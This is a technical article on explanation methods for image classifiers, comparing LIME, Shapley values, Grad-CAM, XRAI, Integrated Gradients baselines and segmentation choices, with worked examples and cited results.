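A single pixel is 0.13% of an MNIST image and 0.002% of a 224×224 photograph. It also tends to resemble its neighbours, so removing it takes away almost no information. Suppose a score depends on whether any pixel in a patch is bright, $f = \max(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, and all $n$ pixels are 1. Covering one pixel with black leaves the score at 1, so single-pixel occlusion assigns every pixel zero importance. Shapley values give each pixel $1/n$ of the credit, which is less than 0.1% for a 35×35 patch. Covering the whole patch, however, lowers the score from 1 to 0.

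Redundancy is one reason to look for a group of pixels that matter together. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, go further and say that individual pixels carry no meaning that a person can interpret. Their approach borrows from data compression. It searches for a small part of the image that preserves the classifier's output when noise replaces everything else:

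$$\min_{s\in[0,1]^n} \; \mathbb E_{v}\Big[d\big(\Phi(x),\,\Phi(x\odot s+(1-s)\odot v)\big)\Big]+\lambda\|s\|_1$$

Here $\Phi$ is the classifier and $s$ is a mask that specifies how much of each pixel to keep. The noise $v$ replaces what the mask removes, and $d$ measures the distortion, which is how much the output changes. The last term penalises every pixel kept, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

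In pixel space, this produces jittery masks. For a photograph of a duck, the mask marked the lower part of the bird and various lines in the water. Much of the jitter comes from the penalty, which is 1,000 times as large for keeping a smooth area of 1,000 pixels as for keeping one pixel. The mask with the lowest penalty therefore often consists of fragments.

*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, describes CartoonX, which solves the same problem with wavelets instead of pixels. A wavelet transform describes an image as a coarse version plus horizontal, vertical and diagonal details at several scales. A few coarse coefficients can cover a large smooth area, while sharp edges require more. CartoonX produces a simplified grey picture that keeps detail only where the classification depends on it. In a street scene labelled "sports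 car", it kept the car and blurred an SUV and some dogs. For the duck, it showed that the surrounding water helped the classification, which a viewer could only have guessed from the pixel mask.

Kolek and colleagues measured distortion on 100 random ImageNet photographs by keeping each method's highest-ranked coefficients, randomising the rest and recording how much the class probabilities changed. CartoonX had the lowest distortion when few coefficients were kept. Wavelets alone don't explain this, because randomly chosen wavelet coefficients were no more efficient than randomly chosen pixels. CartoonX minimises distortion directly, so its lead over gradient methods is unsurprising. The comparison with pixel masks is fairer, since both methods minimise distortion, and CartoonX achieved lower distortion with sparser masks at every penalty tested.

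It is less certain that people understand the pictures better, because the only evidence is examples. Some are informative, such as one where a network mistook a dog on a leopard-patterned chair for an Egyptian cat, and CartoonX joined the dog's head to the chair to form a cat's body. On other photographs CartoonX produced nothing interpretable, and the established methods mostly did no better. CartoonX is also slow, taking 45 seconds for one image, compared with 34 for the pixel mask and half a second for Integrated Gradients. Readers also need to be told that an area that is black in the explanation may still be relevant if it was black in the photograph.

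### No colour means "absent"

Integrated Gradients has a similar problem with black pixels, which it scores zero when the baseline is black. In a photograph, those pixels can be part of the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a killer whale image that Inception v4 classified correctly, but where the whale's black parts scored zero.

A linear model shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a black pixel ($x_i = 0$) has weight −3, so that darkness there favours "killer whale". Its score is $-3(0 - x'_i)$, which is 0 with a black baseline, 1.5 with mid-grey and 3 with white, even though the model and photograph are the same. With a white baseline, the whale's white patches would score 0, and any other constant colour would do the same to pixels of that colour.

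Researchers have tried several replacements:

- The valid image farthest from the photograph differs from it at every pixel, but it still contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it doesn't represent absence.
- A blurred copy hides detail in a way people find natural. Pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change, however, so the map favours edges and fine texture.
- Random colours have no fixed blind spot, but some pixels will happen to be close to their random baseline and get too little credit.
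- Averaging over many random baselines evens out these accidents. Someone still has to choose the distribution from which the baselines come.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also argues that the black baseline is often pathological because the straight path from black to the photograph begins with images unlike any in the training data, where training has not constrained the slopes. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) defends black as the choice closest to how people and models perceive images. It treats an attribution as an explanation of the difference between two images, and lets developers choose any pair to compare. On that view, a zero attribution for the whale's black skin is correct, since the skin does not differ from the baseline. But it is still a poor answer to someone asking which parts of the photograph made the network choose "killer whale".

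Colour also makes the sign of a score harder to interpret. MNIST strokes are always bright on black, so a positive slope means that more ink at that pixel would favour the digit. In photographs, a dark ball on a light background and a light ball on a dark one can produce slopes of opposite sign for the same class. *SmoothGrad* therefore keeps the signs for MNIST but finds that absolute values give clearer pictures for ImageNet, although they no longer separate evidence for the class from evidence against it.

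### Evidence in texture and background

Some of the scatter may be accurate. A network can use fur, feathers, grass or water, none of which forms a compact outline like a pen stroke, so a faithful map has to spread its scores. When the network uses the background, as with the water around the duck, a map that marks only the animal would mislead. The Integrated Gradients map of a goldfinch in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* highlights the green background, but we can't tell from the picture alone whether the network used the background or the black baseline caused the highlighting.

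*SmoothGrad* raises the possibility that the speckle is faithful, meaning that the seemingly random pixels are central to the network's decision. Kim and colleagues (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image with a 10×10 patch of random colours and trained a network on the result. The patch carried no information about the class, and accuracy was about the same as without it, but the gradient maps still gave it nonzero scores.

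Kim and colleagues then covered parts of the network's internal activations for 100 images. Covering activations at the object's position affected the decision much more than covering those in the background, yet the network's filters seemed to pass on object and background features about equally often. This suggests that networks carry irrelevant features forward and that the gradient picks them up. They add that their random patch does not prove that all noise is irrelevant.

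The disagreement depends partly on what an explanation is for. Nonzero slopes in the random patch correctly show that changing those pixels would change the score a little, but they are a bad guide to why the network recognised the object. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make a similar distinction. An engineer debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including unstable background noise. Someone who wants to understand the model and the subject of the photograph needs the features the model uses consistently, even if the map leaves something out.

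### Edits too small to see

Another way to explain a classification is to show the smallest edit that would change it. On a photograph, this edit is usually invisible. Such edits are known as adversarial perturbations, and simple arithmetic explains why they can be so faint. Near an image, the lead of the winning class over its rival is roughly linear, with slope $w_i$ for input value $i$. Moving every value by $\epsilon$ in its most damaging direction reduces the lead by

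$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

This sum has 784 terms for a digit and 150,528 for a photograph. Suppose the lead is 1 and the average slope is 0.01 in both cases. Erasing the lead for the digit takes a change of at least 0.13 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and in practice more, because black pixels can't get darker. A change that large is visible as a grey haze on the black background. For the photograph, it takes about 0.0007, less than a fifth of the smallest brightness step an ordinary 8-bit image can store. Real slopes vary from network to network, but the number of terms puts photographs at a large disadvantage, and their texture helps to hide the change.

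Digits also differ from one another by fewer pixels than photographed objects do, so a network that has learned their shapes may change its answer when a few pixels turn white. An edit confined to a few pixels has to change each of them strongly, and on a digit it can look like a changed stroke, such as the one that would turn Hsieh and colleagues' 7 into a 9. Small edits to digits aren't always this meaningful, since a network may also respond to faint patterns that don't look like strokes. In a photograph, turning one dog breed into another would mean changing the coat, muzzle and ears together, but a network changes its answer after a much smaller edit. The reader then sees two photographs that look identical but have different labels.

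Producing readable edits therefore requires an extra constraint. Diallo and colleagues train a generator to produce edited images that look realistic and stay close to a real example of the target class. They demonstrate these edits on a misclassified MNIST digit. In their comparison of explanation methods, they report scores for the whole MNIST test set but show example pictures for ImageNet.

Changing the network can also help. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly even after someone has edited them to fool it, which discourages it from relying on faint patterns. Kim and colleagues cite three earlier papers that found much cleaner gradient maps in networks trained this way. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does, were robust and also had explanations that agreed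 better with human reasoning. Muzellec and colleagues expect their filter to remove little from the gradients of such networks, because those gradients are smooth by design.

However, these clearer maps explain a different model. An engineer who has to explain an existing classifier would need to retrain or replace it to get a clearer map, and that map would not show what the original classifier relied on.

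## How do region-level explanations work, and what do they gain on photographs?

Region-level methods can produce clearer maps of photographs without changing the classifier. Most score a few dozen patches. LIME and Shapley-value methods score patches by removing them and recording how the output changes. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, and XRAI adds up the pixel scores in each region.

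### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only a classifier's outputs and so works with any model. It explains a photograph in five steps:

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the photograph into $d$ superpixels.
2. LIME makes altered copies by switching off random sets of superpixels. A vector $z$ of ones and zeros describes each copy, with $z_j = 0$ where a baseline value replaces superpixel $j$.
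3. The classifier scores every copy.
4. Each copy gets a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
5. A linear model learns to predict the classifier's scores from the vectors $z$ alone.

The last step is a weighted regression:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi_k \big(f(x_k) - \beta_0 - \beta^\top z_k\big)^2 + \Omega(\beta), \qquad \pi_k = e^{-D(x,\,x_k)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $x_k$ is the $k$th copy, $D$ is its distance from the original and $\beta_j$ is the score of superpixel $j$. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues allow only $K$ superpixels to have a nonzero score. They select these superpixels with the lasso, a regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the scores by least squares.

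In one example, the Inception network gave a picture of an acoustic guitar a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar" and 0.24 for "acoustic guitar". With $K = 10$, the superpixels for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake looks reasonable. One such explanation took about ten minutes in 2016.

The default settings of the LIME software differ a little from the original description. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports that the software makes 1,000 copies of the image and, in each copy, replaces each superpixel by its own average colour with a probability of ½. It then fits the model with ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients without removing any, and users usually look at the five highest coefficients. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019)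 gives the default as 50 superpixels, and Garreau and Mardaoui counted about 60 on average in their photographs.

Few of these copies are close to the original, even though the L in LIME stands for "local". With 50 superpixels, nearly every copy is missing between 15 and 35 of them. The default weights only partly correct for this. If the original has a weight of 1, a copy with half its superpixels gets 0.50, and a copy with only one gets 0.003.

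Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what the coefficients converge to as the number of copies grows. If all copies have equal weight, the score of a superpixel is

$$\beta_j = \mathbb E[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb E[f \mid z_j = 0],$$

the average output with the superpixel minus the average output without it. LIME is thus a form of occlusion in which other parts of the image are missing at random too. The formula also shows a weakness of the default baseline value. Replacing an evenly coloured superpixel with its own average colour changes nothing, so the superpixel scores about zero even if the classifier depends on it. The black skin of a killer whale can therefore disappear from a LIME map, just as it does from Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

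The coefficients describe the linear model, so they explain the classifier only if the two behave alike. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, checked this on six networks trained to predict how authentic people find AI-generated pictures. They used up to 150 superpixels and 1,200 copies per image, and kept each superpixel with a probability of 0.7. The linear model reproduced about 43% to 60% of the variation in outputs, depending on the network. A LIME map looks equally neat whether the fit is good or bad, so readers need this percentage alongside it.

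### Shapley values for segments

Shapley values can use the same on-off segments. A coalition is then a set of segments that stay visible while the baseline value covers the rest. Treating each pixel of a 224×224 photograph separately gives $2^{50{,}176}$ coalitions. Using 50 segments reduces this to $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, but evaluating them all at 1,000 images a second would still take more than 35,000 years.

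Sampling becomes practical, however, because one random order of revealing the segments takes only 50 runs of the network. Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if it has no penalty and uses these weights for $M$ segments, $|z|$ of them visible:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

This version, called Kernel SHAP, puts the most weight on images that are nearly empty or nearly complete, while LIME gives nearly empty images almost no weight. With 50 segments, the images that keep just one segment have about 13 times as much total weight in Kernel SHAP as those that keep 25. The documentation of DIANNA, a software library for explaining models, gives a default of $2M + 2{,}048$ runs for Kernel SHAP with $M$ segments, or 2,148 runs for 50 segments.

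The choice of weights affects the scores. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if it detects a complete shape and 0 otherwise, and the shape spans $p$ superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui show that LIME gives each of these superpixels a score of about $1/2^{p-1}$ when the weights are nearly equal, and they confirmed this on an MNIST digit. The Shapley value of each superpixel is $1/p$. With five superpixels, LIME's scores are about 0.06 each and add up to about 0.3, while the Shapley values are 0.2 each and add up to 1, the full change in the output.

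### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* uses regions that already exist inside a convolutional network. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps $A^k$, small grids whose values are high where a learned pattern occurs in the image. The method averages the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ cells of each map, uses the result as that map's weight and adds up the weighted maps:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

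Setting negative totals to zero removes regions that probably favour other classes. Interpolation then enlarges the grid to the photograph's size. The grid has 14×14 cells in VGG-16 and 7×7 in common ResNets, so a smooth heatmap of 50,176 pixels may contain only 49 separate measurements.

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, far less computation than LIME or occlusion. Its maps also depend clearly on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat and the map for "boxer" covers only the dog, while guided backpropagation produces almost the same picture for both classes.

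### XRAI

XRAI groups the scores from a pixel map into regions. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) designed it after noticing that Integrated Gradients can be unreliable for single pixels but steadier for larger areas. They constructed functions of two pixels that peak at one point, so changing either pixel makes the output drop sharply. Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of the pixels a score of zero, because its path runs through inputs far from the peak. Completeness still fixes the sum of the two scores, so the pair gets the right total credit.

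The method has three parts. First, it segments the photograph six times at different scales, which produces large and small segments that overlap, and widens each segment by 5 pixels to include the edges around it. It then computes Integrated Gradients with a black and a white baseline, so that neither black nor white pixels automatically score zero. Finally, it builds up a mask $M$ by repeatedly adding the segment $s$ with the highest score per pixel not yet covered:

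$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s \setminus M|}\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} a_i$$

XRAI ranks segments by the order in which they join the mask. Because it sums pixel scores with their signs, positive and negative speckle tends to cancel out, and evidence against the class tends to offset evidence for it. Suppose that adding a cat to an empty image raises the output for "cat" from 0 to 1, and adding a dog then lowers it to 0.6. The scores of the dog's pixels should sum to about −0.4, even if some are high and positive, so XRAI adds the dog late.

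XRAI also divides each region's total score by its area, which can change the ranking. If a sky segment has 5,000 pixels scoring 0.001 each and an eye has 200 pixels scoring 0.01 each, the sky has the larger total, 5 against 2, but XRAI picks the eye first because its score per pixel is ten times higher. A method that removes whole regions would rank the sky first if the pixel scores were accurate, so two region maps can differ without either being wrong.

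Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the methods on ImageNet by blurring each photograph completely and then sharpening the highest-scored areas first. They measured how quickly the probability of the original class recovered as the image's compressed file size grew. Higher scores are better:

| Method | ResNet50 | Inception |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.601 |
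| Edge detector (control heatmap) | 0.473 | 0.403 |
| Gradient × input | 0.315 | 0.298 |
| Random pixels | 0.445 | 0.278 |

Both region methods did much better than the pixel methods, and gradient × input did worse than the edge detector. Part of the gap probably comes from using file size as the measure, because scattered sharp pixels make a blurred image harder to compress. The researchers chose file size because they thought counting pixels would penalise connected regions.

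Adding up pixel scores over regions can also give different results from removing the regions. Garreau and Mardaoui summed Integrated Gradients over LIME's superpixels and compared the five highest with LIME's own five. They divided the number of superpixels on both lists by the number on either list, which gives 1 for identical lists and about 0.05 for random ones. The result was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, but between 0.35 and 0.43 for three ImageNet networks, or roughly three shared superpixels out of five.

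### How large a region is on a photograph and on a digit

Fifty segments are a very different size on the two datasets:

| | Photograph, 224×224 | MNIST digit, 28×28 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 50,176 | 784 |
| Pixels per segment, with 50 segments | about 1,000 | about 16 |
| Pixels per cell, with a 7×7 grid | 1,024 | 16 |

In a photograph, a region of 1,000 pixels can hold a dog's eye or a patch of grass. It is nearly as large as the 35×35 square that *Grad-CAM* found to be a good compromise for occlusion. Sixteen pixels make a 4×4 block, enough for a short piece of a pen stroke. Readers can already make out single pixels on a digit, so blocks of 16 add little readability. A region of 1,000 pixels would cover the whole digit, so researchers cannot use MNIST to test regions of the size that photographs need.

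Digits make region methods look good for the same reason they make pixel heatmaps look good. Only about 160 of a typical digit's 784 pixels contain ink, enough to fill ten segments. Switching off a black segment changes nothing if the baseline value is black or the segment's average colour, so LIME and Shapley values give it zero and the remaining segments trace the digit. In one of Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments, LIME gave zero to an entirely black superpixel in the lower right corner of an MNIST image, even though the linear model being explained had its highest weights there.

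A clear LIME or SHAP map of a digit is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on ImageNet. It does not show whether superpixels follow object parts, whether a baseline value can erase fur or grass, or whether a linear model can approximate a deep network.

### What larger units gain

First, region-level explanations give people less to read. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that nobody can understand a prediction from hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even if every weight can be inspected. Five or ten highlighted superpixels are few enough to name, and they often have recognisable shapes, such as a fretboard or an ear.

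Using fewer units also saves computation. Re Depaolini and Hasson used both LIME and a method that centres a mask on each pixel in turn, at three mask sizes. For a 224×224 image, the pixel-by-pixel method needs 150,528 runs of the network, compared with 1,200 for their version of LIME.

Removing a region is more likely to affect the classifier than removing a pixel, so the method in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) removes connected patches. The patches overlap, and each pixel's score is the average over all the patches that contain it. An earlier version, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), compared patch sizes on a photograph of an elephant. To the researchers' surprise, removing a single pixel had some effect on the prediction, and the smallest patches showed the outlines of objects most clearly. Larger patches gave a better impression of which parts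 were evidence for or against the class, and 10×10 pixels was generally a good compromise.

Gevaert and colleagues found a similar advantage for segments when testing heatmaps. One common test removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the drop in the model's output matches the sum of the removed pixels' scores. On high-dimensional images, removing random segments instead gave results with less noise relative to the signal.

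### What larger units lose

A region's score does not show which detail inside it mattered. *Grad-CAM* acknowledges that its map can locate a cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat" over other cats. This is a serious limitation on ImageNet because it has many similar classes. If the maps for two dog breeds both cover the head, they don't explain why the network chose one breed over the other.

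*Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) describes the same problem with XRAI, applied to a model that predicts which elements on a phone screen look tappable. Summarising by region may leave out details that Integrated Gradients would show. The paper adds that people needed practice to use the heatmaps fully, and that XRAI's values are not comparable between images. Some evidence also has no location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", and the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain that label.

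Features split across superpixels receive less credit. Suppose a classifier's score rises by 1 if a whole saw blade is visible and by 0.3 if a maker's logo is visible. If the blade extends over four superpixels and the logo fits inside one, LIME gives each piece of the blade about 0.125 and the logo 0.3. The logo then ranks first, although the blade raises the score more than three times as much. Shapley values give each piece of the blade 0.25, which reduces the error but still leaves the logo first. Garreau and Mardaoui note that LIME's score for a shape halves even when only a sliver of it falls into a second superpixel. For this reason, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, treat the segmentation as part of the explanation.

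Large, smooth regions can also make a wrong map look convincing. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace one such error to the step where Grad-CAM averages the gradients. Take a single feature map with four cells, and a network that uses only the top two:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

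The average gradient is 1, so the Grad-CAM map equals $A$ and its highest score, 4, falls on a cell the network does not use. HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin's alternative, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the maps, which here gives 6 and 2 in the top row and zero below. In their experiments on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs, Grad-CAM often produced larger and smoother highlights than the model's behaviour justified.

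Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, demonstrated the error on a trained ImageNet classifier. They modified VGG-16 so that its final layers received nothing from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of the last feature maps. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the network's output. It still placed the right class among its top five for 87% of photographs. They then made pictures with two objects of the same class, one within those 54 rows and one above them. Grad-CAM and several related methods also highlighted much of the unused area.

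They found the same effect on an MNIST digit, using a small network with random weights and no access to the lower half of the image. They also proved that in a simple network of this kind with more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image is not black. A Grad-CAM map can therefore highlight parts of a digit that the network does not use. Grad-CAM had passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests, which cannot detect this error.

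The masked network also shows that enlarging the grid is an approximation. Cutting off 64% of the rows in the feature maps removed the influence of only 24% of the photograph, because each cell responds to pixels far outside its own square. So even a correct cell score may appear over the wrong part of the photograph.

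## How much does a region-level explanation depend on how the image is divided?

A region-level explanation gives each predefined region a single score. If one region contains a dog's ear and the fence behind it, both get the same score, even if the classifier ignores the fence. Dividing the same photograph differently can therefore change the explanation without any change to the classifier.

Pihlgren and Främling (*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, 2024) measured how much the way an image is divided matters, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They took five methods that cover regions of an image and record the network's output, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, and recombined their parts in over 300 ways. The regions were either the cells of a 7×7 grid or about 49 superpixels from SLIC, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. They scored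 faithfulness much as Muzellec and colleagues did. They covered the lowest-scored pixels first, then repeated the test with the highest-scored pixels first, and took the difference in average class probability between the two.

Replacing the grid with SLIC raised this score from about 15% to between 17% and 18%. Changing the formula that turns outputs into region scores made a difference of only about 1 percentage point among the four methods tested under the same conditions. Blending the scores at region boundaries also helped, and it helped the grid more than SLIC, perhaps because a grid's straight edges often cut through objects.

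The number of altered copies mattered even more. LIME's score rose from 6.8 with 50 randomly altered copies to 24.1 with 400, so a poor map can come from too few copies as well as from unsuitable regions. Pihlgren and Främling also caution that a better score may not mean the map is more useful to people.

### What sets the boundaries

Two Shapley-value methods use new kinds of region. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) merges similar neighbouring pixels into larger and larger regions. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) uses areas that are brighter or darker than their surroundings. The table compares them with older options, including PartitionSHAP, from the SHAP software, and Segment Anything, a neural network that outlines objects in all kinds of images.

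| Regions | What sets the boundaries | What the classifier's output affects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | geometry | scores only |
| Superpixels | colour and position | scores only |
| PartitionSHAP | repeated halving of rectangles | scores, and which rectangles to halve again |
| ShapBPT | similarity of neighbouring regions | scores, and which regions to split again |
| Segment Anything masks | a separate neural network | scores only |
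| MorphoSHAP shapes | grey levels | scores only |

PartitionSHAP starts with the whole image and cuts it in half across its longer side. Write $v(T)$ for the classifier's score when only region $T$ is visible. The first half, $T_1$, then gets

$$a(T_1) = \tfrac12\big[v(T_1) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(T_1 \cup T_2) - v(T_2)\big],$$

which is its average contribution with the other half hidden and with it visible. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.6 for the left half alone, 0.2 for the right half alone, 1 for both and 0 for neither. The left half gets 0.7 and the right half 0.3. PartitionSHAP then divides the left half, because it has the higher score, and keeps the right half as one block that is either entirely visible or entirely hidden. It continues until it has used up its budget of network runs. The results are Owen values, an approximation to Shapley values that needs far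 fewer combinations.

Dividing every region down to depth $d$ takes on the order of $4^d$ runs, so each further level roughly quadruples the computation. Rectangular cuts often slice through an object, and the method then needs many levels to separate it from the background. ShapBPT tries to reach the object in fewer cuts. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

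$$C \times A \times \sqrt{P}.$$

For the merged region, $C$ is the sum of the squared colour ranges, $A$ is the area and $P$ is the perimeter. Small, compact regions of even colour therefore merge first. Undoing the merges, starting with the last, gives a series of cuts that tend to follow visible edges.

In both methods, the classifier's output determines which regions are divided further but doesn't change where the boundaries are. If a brown dog lies on a brown carpet, ShapBPT may merge parts of the dog with parts of the carpet early, and separating them could take many splits.

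Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT on seven combinations of model and dataset, four of which used ImageNet photographs. Averaged over all seven, ShapBPT with only 100 network runs did better than most other methods. Two of the four quality measures compared the map with an outline of the object. These measures favour regions that follow edges, and a good score on them doesn't show that the network used the whole object. The other two measured how the network's output changed as regions were added or removed, and ShapBPT also did well on those.

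Prabhakaran and colleagues later got a more mixed result on ImageNet. The model's output fell faster with ShapBPT's regions than with rectangles when they removed the highest-scored regions first, but it recovered faster with rectangles when they added those regions first.

Segment Anything produces masks of regions that people can often name. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) replaces LIME's superpixels with these masks, arranged in a hierarchy, and leaves the rest of LIME unchanged. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) describes Explain Any Concept, which also scores these masks but uses a simpler stand-in for the classifier to save computation. The survey warns that applying the method to medical images could produce explanations in terms of unrelated concepts. The masks reflect what Segment Anything learned to outline, which may differ from what the classifier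 uses. They also don't form the regular tree of splits that ShapBPT needs, so Rashid and colleagues could not simply substitute them for their own regions.

In some fields, experts have already defined the regions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) averages finished heatmaps over regions, which can come from an anatomical atlas. The atlas regions are the same for every patient, so they can be ranked across a whole dataset. ImageNet has no equivalent, since a photograph of a dog and one of a teapot have no parts in common.

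### Superpixels on scanned documents

Superpixels did better than a grid on ImageNet, but Telnoff and colleagues found that grids did better on scanned documents. Like MNIST digits, documents consist of marks on a mostly empty background. They trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scans in 16 classes, and used LIME to explain its answers for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with plain grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the writing. They also combined the boxes with grids of different sizes.

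They measured consistency as the rank correlation between the region scores from repeated LIME runs on the same document, and fit as the share of the variation in the classifier's output that LIME's linear model reproduces. They also measured the output while adding regions to a black page (insertion) or removing them from the full page (deletion), starting with the highest-scored regions.

| Regions | Consistency | Fit | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
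|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and one region for the rest | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and a 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes had the best insertion and deletion scores. But the 4×4 grid gave the most consistent regions even though it ignores the content of the page, so stable results must depend on more than meaningful boundaries. Consistency fell as the number of regions grew, because LIME has to estimate more coefficients from the same number of altered copies. Text boxes with a fine grid were less consistent than SLIC.

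Adding a single region for everything outside the text boxes cut the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179, though the boxes did not change. Whether blank paper counts as a region can therefore change a faithfulness score more than fourfold.

The choice of regions also affected whether LIME revealed a known flaw. Many RVL-CDIP documents carry identification codes that give away their class, and earlier studies found that obscuring these codes makes classifiers much less accurate. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents, and with text boxes, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and in the other 10 its average rank was about 39. The codes are small, so SLIC tends to merge them with the surrounding paper.

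This comparison shows that an analyst using SLIC could overlook a shortcut that other regions make obvious. The same could happen with an ImageNet classifier that relies on a small watermark or label. The comparison includes only documents in which text boxes ranked the code first, so it can't show how often SLIC finds a code that text boxes miss.

### MorphoSHAP's shapes and its user study

MorphoSHAP finds its regions by applying a series of brightness thresholds to the image. At each threshold, it collects the connected areas that are darker or brighter than the threshold and fills any holes in them. Any two of the resulting shapes are either separate or nested, like a pupil inside an eye. MorphoSHAP discards shapes that overlap too much with those it has already chosen, and Kernel SHAP scores the rest using 1,024 altered images.

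MorphoSHAP also gives each shape a size and a geometric label such as "circle", "rectangle" or "elongated". The explanation can then show, for example, that a large elongated structure and a small circular one support the prediction. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested the labels on 493 traffic signs with known shapes, and MorphoSHAP found and correctly named the shape in 74% of them. They acknowledge that the method may work less well when a prediction depends on fine texture, such as fur or feathers.

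On ImageNet, MorphoSHAP had the best insertion and deletion scores of the eleven methods compared. However, these tests add and remove each method's own units, so the size and shape of those units can affect the ranking. In a test on 100 ImageNet photographs and 100 satellite images, MorphoSHAP's insertion score fell from 0.875 with the standard eight size bands to 0.737 with four. Increasing the number of altered images from 128 to 4,096 did not change the insertion score.

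Prabhakaran and colleagues also ran a user study with 43 participants and 976 trials, using photographs from 150 ImageNet classes. Participants saw a heatmap and the part of the photograph it selected, and had to identify the object from four options or answer "not sure". For MorphoSHAP, this part was its highest-scored shape, and the other methods could show the same number of pixels. Participants then saw the full photograph with its correct label and all four heatmaps, and picked the one or two that gave the clearest and most accurate explanation.

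| Method | Correct guesses | Share of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 15.2% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% | 60.1% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% | not given |

With about 240 trials per method, the 2-point gap between Grad-CAM and MorphoSHAP could easily be due to chance. MorphoSHAP had the shortest median decision time, 6.78 seconds, but the differences were not statistically significant. Participants clearly preferred MorphoSHAP's pictures but did not recognise more objects with them than with Grad-CAM's.

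Guessing the object tests readability, because participants need to recognise the visible part but don't need to know anything about the classifier. If a person cut out the dog's head by hand, without running the network, participants would probably guess "dog" nearly every time. If a network recognised ducks by the water around them, a faithful map would show water and participants would guess wrongly. The preference question has a similar weakness, since participants couldn't check which map was accurate. In the smaller study by Rashid and colleagues, 20 people ranked ShapBPT first in 51% of cases and Grad-CAM in 33%, but this also measured only which map people found most helpful.

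### When several regions are each enough

Even with good regions, a single heatmap can hide how they work together. Suppose a classifier recognises a goldfinch from its head and wing. Three quite different rules give both parts the same Shapley value:

| Visible part | Either part is enough | Both parts are necessary | Each part adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
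| Wing only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
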